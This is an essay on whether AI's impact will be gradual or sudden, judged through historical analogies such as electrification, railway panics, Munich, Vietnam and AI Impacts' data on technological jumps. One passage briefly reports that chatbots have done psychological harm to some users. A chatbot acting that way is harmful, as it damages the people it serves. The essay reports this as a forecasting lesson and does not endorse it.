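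Software engineering, where AI adoption has been fastest, is the test case in 2026 for the view that change will be continuous. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan accepted that AI now writes most code, but said that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides cognitive work into three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. He argues that AI compresses the middle layer, and the other two expand to fill the time saved. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why AI should not take over those layers too within three, five or ten years. Narayanan's claim about accountability is plausible for existing firms, but a few years of employment figures are not enough to establish that it will hold for decades.

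Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists further essays from 2026 that apply the framework to legal services and to AI agents that attempt research. In October 2026, Narayanan was still defending the framework against the idea that AI is too alien for comparisons with past technologies to hold, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not apply the electricity argument to misuse of AI. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). As they describe his position, he agrees that effects on jobs will be slow but thinks that AI's dangers are abnormal, because its developers do not know in advance what abilities will emerge. They replied in May that their views on misuse never depended on slow adoption, because a criminal can use a new hacking tool without the kind of redesign that factories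 needed for electric motors. Those views depend instead on whether defenders gain more than attackers, and on making society more resilient. So even if the history of electric motors is a good guide to AI's economic effects, it is no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Failed alarms

A looser argument for continuity is that people panic about every new technology and the panics come to nothing. Railways are the usual example. In the 1860s and 1870s, British newspapers carried stories of passengers supposedly driven mad by the noise and shaking of trains. In an even better-known story, Bavarian doctors warned in 1835 that the mere sight of a fast train would cause a furious delirium, and asked for a high fence along the track. Historians have looked for the doctors' report without finding it, so the story may be a later invention.

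Other alarms look more reasonable. Fat Tail Daily's *Mind the Gap* (2026), an investment newsletter, compares people who fear AI with the "doomers" who thought electricity "an unrestrained demon", a phrase from an 1889 magazine cartoon. In October of that year a live wire killed a lineman, John Feeks, above a busy Manhattan street. Electricity became safer partly because people feared it, and crews soon began cutting down the city's overhead cables.

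People have readily raised alarms about harmless things, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that people raise alarms about 90 per cent of harmless technologies and 95 per cent of dangerous ones. If a technology had a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before the alarm, it would have about a 10.5 per cent chance after it. Someone who dismisses a danger because people have always worried is treating the alarm as evidence of safety, which would make sense only if people were more likely to raise alarms about harmless things than about dangerous ones.

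Some warnings came true. In 1925 public health experts warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the population, and the United States did not finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. If governments had acted before the hole appeared, some people would now count the warning as false.

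Past warnings of disaster are hard to score as right or wrong. Programmers feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored the year as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong, but countries that had spent much less also had few failures, so it is unclear how much the repairs prevented. Warnings of human extinction cannot be scored fairly, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some histories leave no observers. Any surviving civilisation would find that no past warning of its extinction had come true, whether the risks had been small or large.

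False alarms about one danger are also weak evidence about another. The fear that trains would drive people mad was wrong because shaking does not cause madness, which has no bearing on whether people can control an AI. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, rather than relying on the history of scientific panics.

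Lists of false alarms leave out harms that nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened, while the psychological harm that chatbots do to some users surprised most observers. They conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly, not that things will be fine.

### Where continuity becomes complacency

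Christiano's argument for continuous change does not imply that there will be time to respond, though many people draw that conclusion from continuity. In the model above, only two years pass between growth of 7 per cent and growth of 50 per cent. Narayanan told Persuasion that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media. A government that moved at that speed, starting in year 2, would act long after the economy had begun doubling every year. Narayanan says that policymakers need to become faster, but he thinks their ordinary tools will be enough because the change will take decades, and that reasoning does not carry over to Christiano's kind of continuity.

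The blogger oliviahelens raises a related objection to the argument from slow adoption in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026). AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that does not mean AI is continuous with past technologies.

Past rates of adoption also may not set a limit for a technology that can do some of its own adopting. An electric motor could not design a new factory or train the workers, but AI can already write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and it may come to do much more of this work. Suppose that adopting a technology takes forty years, with tasks done one after another, and that AI can do three-quarters of the work almost instantly. The remaining quarter still takes ten years. If AI can do 95 per cent, the rest takes two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of the work only people can do or are allowed to do.

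Narayanan and Kapoor think that share is large. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, drug trials need human volunteers, and laws require someone to be liable. They argue that an AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design. But a new company has no existing organisation to change, just as a new single-storey factory had no shafts to remove. Mounk suggested to Narayanan that firms built around AI from the start might work quite differently.

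Adoption is most likely to speed up inside AI companies, which can apply new systems to their own research without persuading a customer or a regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that automation would expand the effective workforces of the leading laboratories from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing research jobs but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a fast takeoff will happen, and expect that effects on the wider economy would be slow even if it did. They concede that self-improving AI could bring some discontinuities in impact, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it, so they want early warning systems for self-improvement.

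## The case that analogies prove little, and what makes one good

People who expect a sudden break and people who expect continuity have each chosen their own examples. A third group thinks that most of these examples support neither side. Some of these critics distrust arguments by analogy, and others think that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, even from history. They are right about many of the analogies people use. But philosophers, political scientists and forecasters have studied analogies for decades, and some kinds work much better than others.

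### Pictures that pass for models

The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, collected ten comparisons used to discuss the dangers of AI, including a superior alien species, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He argues that such comparisons give listeners a detailed picture of how future AI systems will behave, although nobody has a model that would justify the details. He accepts analogies that only explain an idea, but objects to using them in place of an argument.

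Barnett discusses an example in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is small and tear your face off when it grows up. He asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised animal can turn on its owner, but it doesn't show that an AI probably will, because that conclusion depends on the choice of animal and not on evidence about AI.

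Barnett does allow analogies as evidence when they are examples from a reference class. Even then, he says, the rigorous procedure is to search for every relevant case, including those that don't fit the pattern.

His critics answered that he couldn't do without analogies either. Barnett had described his own expectations, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and grow more integrated with it, and some readers thought this sounded a lot like children. He had labelled the passage a picture, not an argument, so the charge of inconsistency is a little unfair. David Manheim made a more serious point in a comment on the post. Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and Manheim doubted that extending a trend is any easier to justify than an analogy, whose assumptions are at least obvious. Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested that people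 offer analogies in pairs, giving the one they favour, a plausible rival, and their reasons for thinking that AI is closer to the first.

A similar dispute broke out over *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. The post lists differences between the dangers of AI and those of engineered diseases. A germ attacks bodies, which hardly change and which doctors have studied for centuries, whereas an AI could also attack computers, governments and power grids. Laboratories have decades of experience with safety rules for germs, and AI developers have very little comparable experience. A commenter named Steve objected to weighing the similarities against the differences. He asked whether he and David, who wrote the post, were more alike than different. Steve argued that the question has no answer until somebody says what the comparison is for, since the two of them are nearly identical in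 a conversation about the heart and blood vessels but probably not in one about films. David replied that in practice people do use the comparison between AI and biorisk without saying what it is for.

Steve's point seems right, and it applies to historical precedents too. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, also treats an analogy as more or less suitable for a purpose, not just right or wrong. In one of its examples, artists who sued the makers of image generators for copyright infringement described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics answered that such a program is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The choice between these analogies matters a great deal for deciding whether the program stores copies, but hardly at all for predicting whether artists will lose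 work.

The survey also gives some evidence that comparisons change people's minds. In a 2011 experiment, people who read a description of crime as a "beast" leaned more towards policing and punishment than people who read about it as a "virus", though most of the virus group still preferred policing.

### Whether ignorance is a reason for calm

Cowen is more sceptical than Barnett. In the Marginal Revolution post that described recent American life as a bubble "outside of history", he argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes ahead, and that nobody has one about AI now. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He distrusts gloomy forecasts in particular because he thinks destroying is easier than creating, so people who try to imagine the future from scratch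 find disaster easy to describe and survival hard, and grow more pessimistic the longer they try.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers who spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but hardly anybody would assume that things would be fine.

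He then considers three better arguments that Cowen might have meant, and objects to each. The first is that new things have hardly ever killed humanity, so the base rate is very low, but nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines more intelligent than people. The second is that a hundred different things might happen and extinction is only one of them, but by that reasoning you could halve the danger by thinking up a hundred more harmless outcomes. The third is that a danger should count for nothing until somebody proves it, which is how some doctors wrongly concluded in early 2020 that the new coronavirus did not spread between people.

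Alexander's rule for total ignorance is shaky too. He says you should assign a probability of 50 per cent to a statement you know nothing about. But if "the ship will attack", "the ship will trade with us" and "the ship will fly past" each get 50 per cent, the total is 150 per cent, when it can't exceed 100. Ignorance by itself doesn't justify a low number or a high one. He says his estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction comes from having thought about the question a lot.

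Cowen has a better argument in the same post, one that doesn't depend on ignorance. He writes that the old stability is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep it, and the choice is between an upheaval that brings great benefits and one that might bring none. But he also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and he supports this with fire and the printing press, both of which turned out well on the whole. So he too is using only a couple of historical cases as a guide.

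### Reference class tennis

In the same reply, Alexander gives an example of reference class tennis, in which each side picks the group of past cases that suits it. One player says that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none killed humanity, so the danger is about zero. The other says that a human species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times and the older species died out each time, so the danger is about 100 per cent.

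The counts of a hundred inventions and a dozen species both have problems. An invention that had killed everybody would have left nobody to count it, and it is far from clear that each new species wiped out the one before. But even perfect counts would hardly help, because the forecast equals whatever chance you gave at the start to AI belonging with the new species rather than the inventions. If you gave it 10 per cent, your forecast is 10 per cent of 100 plus 90 per cent of zero, which is 10 per cent. If you gave it 60 per cent, your forecast is 60 per cent.

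Reference classes are very useful when people agree on them. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a small team working on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member guessed how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the ministry, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced colleague to recall similar projects. The colleague said that about 40 per cent of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

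Forecasting of this kind is what "outside view" originally meant. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argues that the term has since lost its meaning and that people should stop using it. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, trusting the experts, and the feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He also listed the things people call the outside view and the things they call the inside view, its supposed opposite, and one model of when transformative AI would arrive was on both lists.

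Kokotajlo worries that people give weak methods undeserved credit because of a strong method's good reputation. He wants people to name the method they used, and he defines an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, with fewer cases and looser similarities. He also quotes somebody who said that since no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff, we have to rely on the outside view to understand one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because we would need past takeoffs to use the outside view well.

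A critical reviewer of the post finds the distinction between outside and inside views extremely helpful, and thinks the slogan "taboo the outside view" has made conversations worse. Another commenter, who liked the post, still uses the two terms to separate arguments based on patterns from arguments about how something works. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to ask people what they mean by "outside view", very sensible, but he stood by his own. For arguments from history, asking is probably enough, because anyone who claims the outside view on technological change ought to be able to list the technologies.

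### "AI is different"

Some people reject historical analogies altogether by saying that AI belongs to no past class of technologies. Sceptics of AI risk complain that this argument can dismiss any precedent. On this reasoning, past inventions don't count because the argument concerns a future superintelligence, and enough intelligence will overcome every obstacle that slowed earlier technologies. Present AI systems don't count either, because they aren't yet superintelligent. No observation could change the mind of somebody who argues this way.

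The complaint is fair when somebody merely asserts a difference, but much weaker when they name the difference and explain why it matters. Electricity and television did not take over all office work, and nobody could have explained how they would, but it is easy to explain how a machine that reads, writes and plans might. Some claims of difference are also testable. If AI differs from the electric motor because it can do some of the work of adopting it, then firms built around AI should reorganise faster than factories did, and in time we can check the figures to see whether they have.

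Sceptics also point out that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to growth. They argue that predictions about something unprecedented should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for modesty, but it applies just as much to people who rely on precedents. If scholars can't agree about what ended slavery, it is hard to say what its end teaches us about any other change.

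### When a likeness carries over

Philosophers have tried to say which similarities and differences matter in an analogy. Counting them does not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a joke example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical structure for swans as "has the same length as" has for lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length are too.

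A closer match can even make an argument from analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold makes life harder.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse wrote analogies out as a table, with the source case in one column and the target case in the other. Each row compares the two cases, and each column shows how the features of one case depend on each other. Hesse argued that in a good analogy, the shared features are causally connected in the source case to the outcome being predicted, and the target is not known to lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists long found it useful to think of heat as a flowing fluid. The analogy failed Hesse's test once they found that heat,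 unlike a fluid, does not keep the same quantity as it flows.

Hesse also wanted the two cases to share observable features, which would rule out most analogies in mathematics. Her demand for a known cause may be too strict as well. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning and laboratory electricity had in common, including their colour, their crooked path and their crack. He predicted that they would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He was right, though he had no theory of why the first twelve features should go with it. He ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made," but nobody can safely run such an experiment for a takeover by AI.

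Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, keeps what is best in Hesse's. It requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Bartha starts with the connection because it determines which differences are critical. For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, so perhaps a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. The strength of this analogy depends on whether each thing the proof for the square relies on has a counterpart in three dimensions, not on whether boxes resemble rectangles.

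On this account, Fermi's nuclear pile is an excellent source case, because the connection between the neutron count and the chain reaction is exact. The second requirement is harder to meet, because nobody knows what in AI would correspond to the neutrons. The connection between electric motors and slow productivity growth is much looser, but its counterpart in AI is easier to look for, because we can observe whether firms have to reorganise before they benefit.

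The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule will separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good one depends on a particular fact that covers both cases. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that they were mountaintops. He could conclude this because sunlight and shadows work the same way on the Moon as on the Earth. If Norton is right, a precedent can at most direct us to a fact of this kind, and that fact is what supports the prediction. An objection in the encyclopedia is that this gives no guidance when the shared fact is itself what people are unsure about, as it is with AI.

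The encyclopedia also notes that calling a conclusion plausible can mean that it is fairly probable or only that it is worth investigating. Many historical analogies make their conclusions plausible only in the second sense, and listeners easily confuse the two.

### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

Politicians have left an unusually good record of misleading analogies. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, met Adolf Hitler in Munich and accepted his demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year Europe was at war. President Lyndon Johnson, while deciding whether to fight in Vietnam, wrote himself a note that giving in would be "another Munich". *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) recounts that Johnson's old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him it would not be. More than 50,000 American soldiers and far more Vietnamese died in the war that followed.

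Yuen Foong Khong, a political scientist, argued in *Analogies at War* (1992) that leaders use analogies to work out what kind of problem they face and what to do about it, not only to sell decisions they have already made. They tend to choose a case that comes easily to mind, as Munich did for Johnson's generation, or one that looks like the present on the surface. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, thinks the same two habits probably led the Obama administration to compare Afghanistan with Vietnam. People drew two different policies from that comparison, depending on how they explained the Vietnam War. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2016), a think tank, expects this to happen in general, because historians rarely agree on one interpretation of the past, and any two situations nearly always have more differences than similarities.

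Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, recommended that officials begin responding to a crisis by listing what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. They were also to list the likenesses and differences of any analogy somebody raised. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the purpose was to slow the "plunge toward action". Open Forum's *History rhymes* explains why writing the lists can help. To say that Ukraine today is like Czechoslovakia in 1938 is to say that the differences don't matter, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That position may be defensible, but it is much harder to defend than a vague remark that the situation reminds somebody of Munich.

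However, listing the differences between two cases is not enough to judge an analogy. In 1965 George Ball, a senior American diplomat, warned that the United States could end up like France, whose army had lost to the same enemy at Dien Bien Phu eleven years earlier. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, listed the differences in a memorandum and rejected the comparison. One difference was that the war had been unpopular in France, but within about three years it was unpopular in the United States too. Bundy's list was accurate when he wrote it, but he had treated public opposition as a fixed feature of the country, when it could result from a long war.

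Khong writes that specialists have found that historical analogies generally lead policymakers astray. That may be so, but scholars have studied disasters more than decisions that went well. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, which helped turn the president's advisers towards a blockade. A bad analogy can also come before a good decision. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Czechoslovakia in the 1930s. Neustadt and May called such analogies false but supported his initial decision to send troops. To find out whether analogies help, we would need to compare how people who use them and people who don't handle the same problems.

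### An experiment with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong ran a comparison of this kind. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that experts would not recognise them. In one, artists occupied a gallery and demanded money from the government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, one of which matched what had happened.

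Some of the experts chose an outcome. The others listed as many similar cases as they could, wrote down the likenesses and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which of the possible outcomes it most resembled. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as the forecast, ignoring any overall impression the expert had formed.

Guessing at random would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Experts without a method were right 32 per cent of the time, and forecasts from the structured analogies 46 per cent. The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Forecasts were right 38 per cent of the time when the expert could think of only one similar case, and 56 per cent when the expert could think of two or more. Accuracy reached 60 per cent when the expert also had direct experience of the most similar case, although only 23 forecasts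 met that condition. Years of experience in managing conflicts did not improve accuracy.

The experts also used their own analogies badly. In 22 cases, an expert made a prediction that the analogies they had listed did not support. These predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' lists, was right 45 per cent of the time.

The results are encouraging but modest, since they cover only eight conflicts and the researchers did not assign the experts to the methods at random. In one conflict, a hostile bid for a telephone company, forecasts from structured analogies were right only 8 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing, so the similar cases that experts knew of mostly suggested the wrong outcome. Green has had better results with role-playing, in which people act out the conflict instead of comparing it with others, and 62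 per cent of those forecasts were correct.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The experts knew about other strikes and takeovers, often from direct experience, and knew how each had ended. Nobody has direct experience of anything similar to the arrival of superhuman AI. Debates about takeoff probably most resemble the group in the experiment with a single analogy, whose forecasts were only ten percentage points better than chance.

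### What a found example is worth

Green and Armstrong suspect that people left to themselves stop searching once they find one analogy that supports their forecast. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after officials compared the site with Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

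An example's value as evidence depends on how someone found it. Suppose one person thinks sudden breaks occur in 2 per cent of cases of a given kind, and another thinks 20 per cent. We can compare the two views by asking how likely the evidence would be under each.

| What we learn | Probability if the rate is 2% | Probability if the rate is 20% | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, drawn at random, is a break | 2% | 20% | 20%, by 10 to 1 |
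| Somebody searched 100 cases and found at least one break | 86.7% | almost 100% | 20%, by about 1.15 to 1 |
| Somebody counted 100 cases and exactly 10 were breaks | 0.003% | 0.34% | 20%, by about 117 to 1 |
| Somebody counted 100 cases and exactly 5 were breaks | 3.5% | 0.0015% | 2%, by over 2,000 to 1 |

For the second row, if the rate is 2 per cent, the chance that 100 cases contain no break is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. If the rate is 20 per cent, the chance is practically zero. So both people expect the search to succeed, and neither should change their mind much when it does. If you had thought the two views equally likely, the random draw would raise your confidence in the higher rate from 50 to 91 per cent, and the successful search would raise it to about 54 per cent.

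In the bottom row, five of the 100 cases are breaks, which is strong evidence that breaks are rare. But a list of those five, published without the total, would probably persuade many readers that breaks are common. Longer lists have the same problem, including Miller's hundred or so precedents. If 2 per cent of cases are breaks, 5,000 cases contain about a hundred, and history has many more than 5,000 cases to search.

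People can remember a biased sample of cases even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Suppose breaks occur in 2 per cent of cases, and people remember every break but only one in ten of the cases where nothing dramatic happened. Out of 100 cases, they remember two breaks and about ten quiet cases, so breaks make up about 17 per cent of what they remember. An honest person who relied on memory would end up close to the 20 per cent view.

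People who argue for continuity have the same problem. If they look for gradual inventions or foolish alarms, such as the fear of railway madness, they will find some, however often sudden breaks occur.

### Five questions to ask of a precedent

Each of these difficulties suggests a question, and together they make a test that works for precedents on either side of the argument.

1. Are the facts right? This includes facts about what would have happened otherwise, which people often assume.
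2. How did somebody choose the case? A case from a full count is evidence about frequency, and one from a search for good examples is hardly any.
3. What caused the outcome? Without an answer, nobody can tell which likenesses matter.
4. Does the target share that cause? This is Bartha's second requirement.
5. What do opposite cases show? If the same cause was present elsewhere and the outcome did not follow, the explanation needs something more.

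We can try the test on the two analogies that Johnson's advisers had in front of them in 1965.

| Question | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Chamberlain gave way and war followed, but nobody knows that firmness would have stopped Hitler | France did lose, to the same enemy in the same country |
| Choice | The crisis that Johnson's generation remembered best | Ball opposed the war and chose a case that supported him |
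| Cause | Hitler wanted much more than he asked for | An enemy willing to accept huge losses for as long as it took, and a public at home that was not |
| Shared cause | Doubtful: North Vietnam's main aim was to unite Vietnam | Largely, though the United States had far more firepower |
| Opposite cases | Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and the two countries became friendlier | Britain defeated a communist insurgency in Malaya by 1960 |

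Dien Bien Phu is the better analogy, mainly on the facts and the shared cause, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Ball's choice was no more neutral than Johnson's. Malaya was a real reason to think that a Western army could win such a war, although its insurgents came mostly from the Chinese minority and no neighbouring state supplied them on anything like the same scale. An official who had worked through the whole table in 1965 would still have had to judge how much American firepower would change the outcome, which neither precedent could have settled.

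## How often technologies have jumped

Estimating how often sudden breaks happen requires counting the cases without one too. For technology, the most thorough attempt is AI Impacts' study of past jumps, which Katja Grace and several colleagues largely finished in 2020. They mainly wanted to learn how easy jumps are to find and the circumstances in which they occur, so their figures are a less reliable guide to frequency than they appear to be.

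### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead. The researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a reward, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each suggestion, they tried to find a measure recorded over a long period, such as the weight of the largest warship. They have not started or have not finished investigating about fifty suggestions. The others yielded 38 trends.

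The researchers compared each new record with the average pace of progress up to the previous record, judging by eye where the trend began. When a trend sped up, they switched to the faster pace only at the third record of the new period, so a burst of progress could count as two jumps but rarely as more. This is presumably why the first two great Egyptian pyramids count as jumps and the three taller ones that followed do not.

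The main study found 88 jumps of ten years or more, in 20 of the 38 trends. These came from only 63 events, because some events moved several trends at once. Ten events produced robust jumps of a century of progress or more. AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists these ten events, and the sizes below come from the main study.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress |
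|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 for weapons |
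| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so these are hardly ten independent cases.

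Of the other 53 events, five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, were robust but put the technology less than a century ahead of its trend. The remaining 48 happened in trends too irregular for the researchers to be confident about the jumps. The Eiffel Tower shows why the researchers distinguish robust jumps from the rest. Compared with the tallest structures ever built, it was about 10,000 years ahead of its time, but only because few structures had been much taller than the tallest pyramid in more than four thousand years. Compared with the structures standing in 1889, it was 54 years ahead, which is the jump the researchers call robust.

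Some famous inventions, including penicillin and the cotton gin, are not on the list. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of earlier machines for removing seeds from cotton, but the data are poor, and American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common, and that a technology's fame is a poor guide to whether it jumped.

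### Why 32 per cent is too high

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained a large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on the share for technologies in general, because the researchers chose trends that appeared to contain jumps.

Selection can raise such a figure far above the true rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, a rate of 3 per cent. If people suggest 20 of those 30 trends and 42 of the other 970, about 32 per cent of the suggested trends will contain a jump. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the study is compatible with a true rate close to 32 per cent or far below it.

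However, the study may have undercounted jumps. The researchers examined some trends for only part of their history, and they did not count a jump as robust when the earlier data were poor, as early data usually are. Neither limitation seems likely to outweigh the effect of deliberately searching for abrupt graphs, but together they mean that 32 per cent is not a strict ceiling.

In the study, each trend had on average about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in any year, but about 14 per cent of all the progress in a trend arrived in such jumps. Rare jumps can supply this much progress because they can be very big. For example, if a trend advances steadily for 1,000 years and has one jump worth 163 years, the jump supplies 163 of 1,163 years' worth of progress, or 14 per cent.

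The yearly rate suits the question of whether a technology will jump next year. Someone who expects AI to progress a very long way within a decade may prefer the 14 per cent, because it is tied to an amount of progress rather than a period of time. But it comes from the same hand-picked trends, so it is probably too high as well.

The yearly rate also depends on the method of averaging. The researchers calculated a rate for each trend and then took the mean. Pooling the years of all the trends instead lowers the rate to about 0.02 per cent, because a few trends include thousands of years with almost no data. For example, if one trend covers 100 years and contains a jump, and another covers 4,900 years and contains none, the mean of their rates is 0.5 per cent a year, but the pooled rate is one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02 per cent a year.

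### Hidden thresholds

Knowing what caused these jumps helps in judging whether similar ones could happen elsewhere. The 1919 flight was a large jump only because aeroplanes took sixteen years to gain enough range to cross the ocean.

A ballistic missile, unlike an aeroplane, has to be fast to cross an ocean, because it is unpowered for most of its flight and its launch speed determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance equal to the square of its launch speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must leave at about 5 kilometres a second, which gives it a ground speed of about 7,000 knots. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to be more than ten times as fast as the aircraft of the day.

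The Soviet R-7 of 1957 was faster still, at about 10,000 knots according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. That cut the trip between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been improving for years, but their progress didn't affect the transatlantic record until one could cross the ocean.

The telegraph also involved a threshold, because a cable that crosses only part of an ocean carries no messages to the other side. In 1865 a cable snapped after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and the speed of transatlantic messages did not change. The working cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took about nine days to cross. At that rate a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages. The 1858 cable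 failed after about a month. The next working cable, in 1866, was so much faster that it counts as another jump of more than a thousand years.

### New physics, and things few people wanted

Nuclear weapons also have a threshold, the critical mass, but the size of their jump came from a new source of energy. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while fission releases far more by splitting their nuclei. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.6 tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 times its own weight. Extending the old trend would not have predicted that, but a physicist who knew how much energy fission releases could have.

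Whether a technology jumped also depends on what people measure. Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness, even though the destruction a single aircraft could cause increased enormously.

The jump in superconductors has a similar explanation. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. By 1986 the highest such temperature on record had slowly risen to a little over 20 degrees above absolute zero, and physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out anything much above 30. That year two researchers found a ceramic that worked at about 30 degrees, which was the scientific surprise but only 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year a related ceramic worked at over 90 degrees. This was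 140 years ahead of the trend, because the record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and the new material added almost 60.

Other jumps happened because somebody built something that almost nobody wanted. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose to about 25 miles. It carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was only accurate enough to hit a city. The German army apparently wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suspects that engineers could have built such a gun earlier if anybody had seen a reason to. The size of the altitude jump is doubtful, though, because Grace gives the earlier record as about one mile, but a balloon in AI Impacts' table had passed four miles in 1803, and unmanned weather balloons had passed 12 miles before the First World War.

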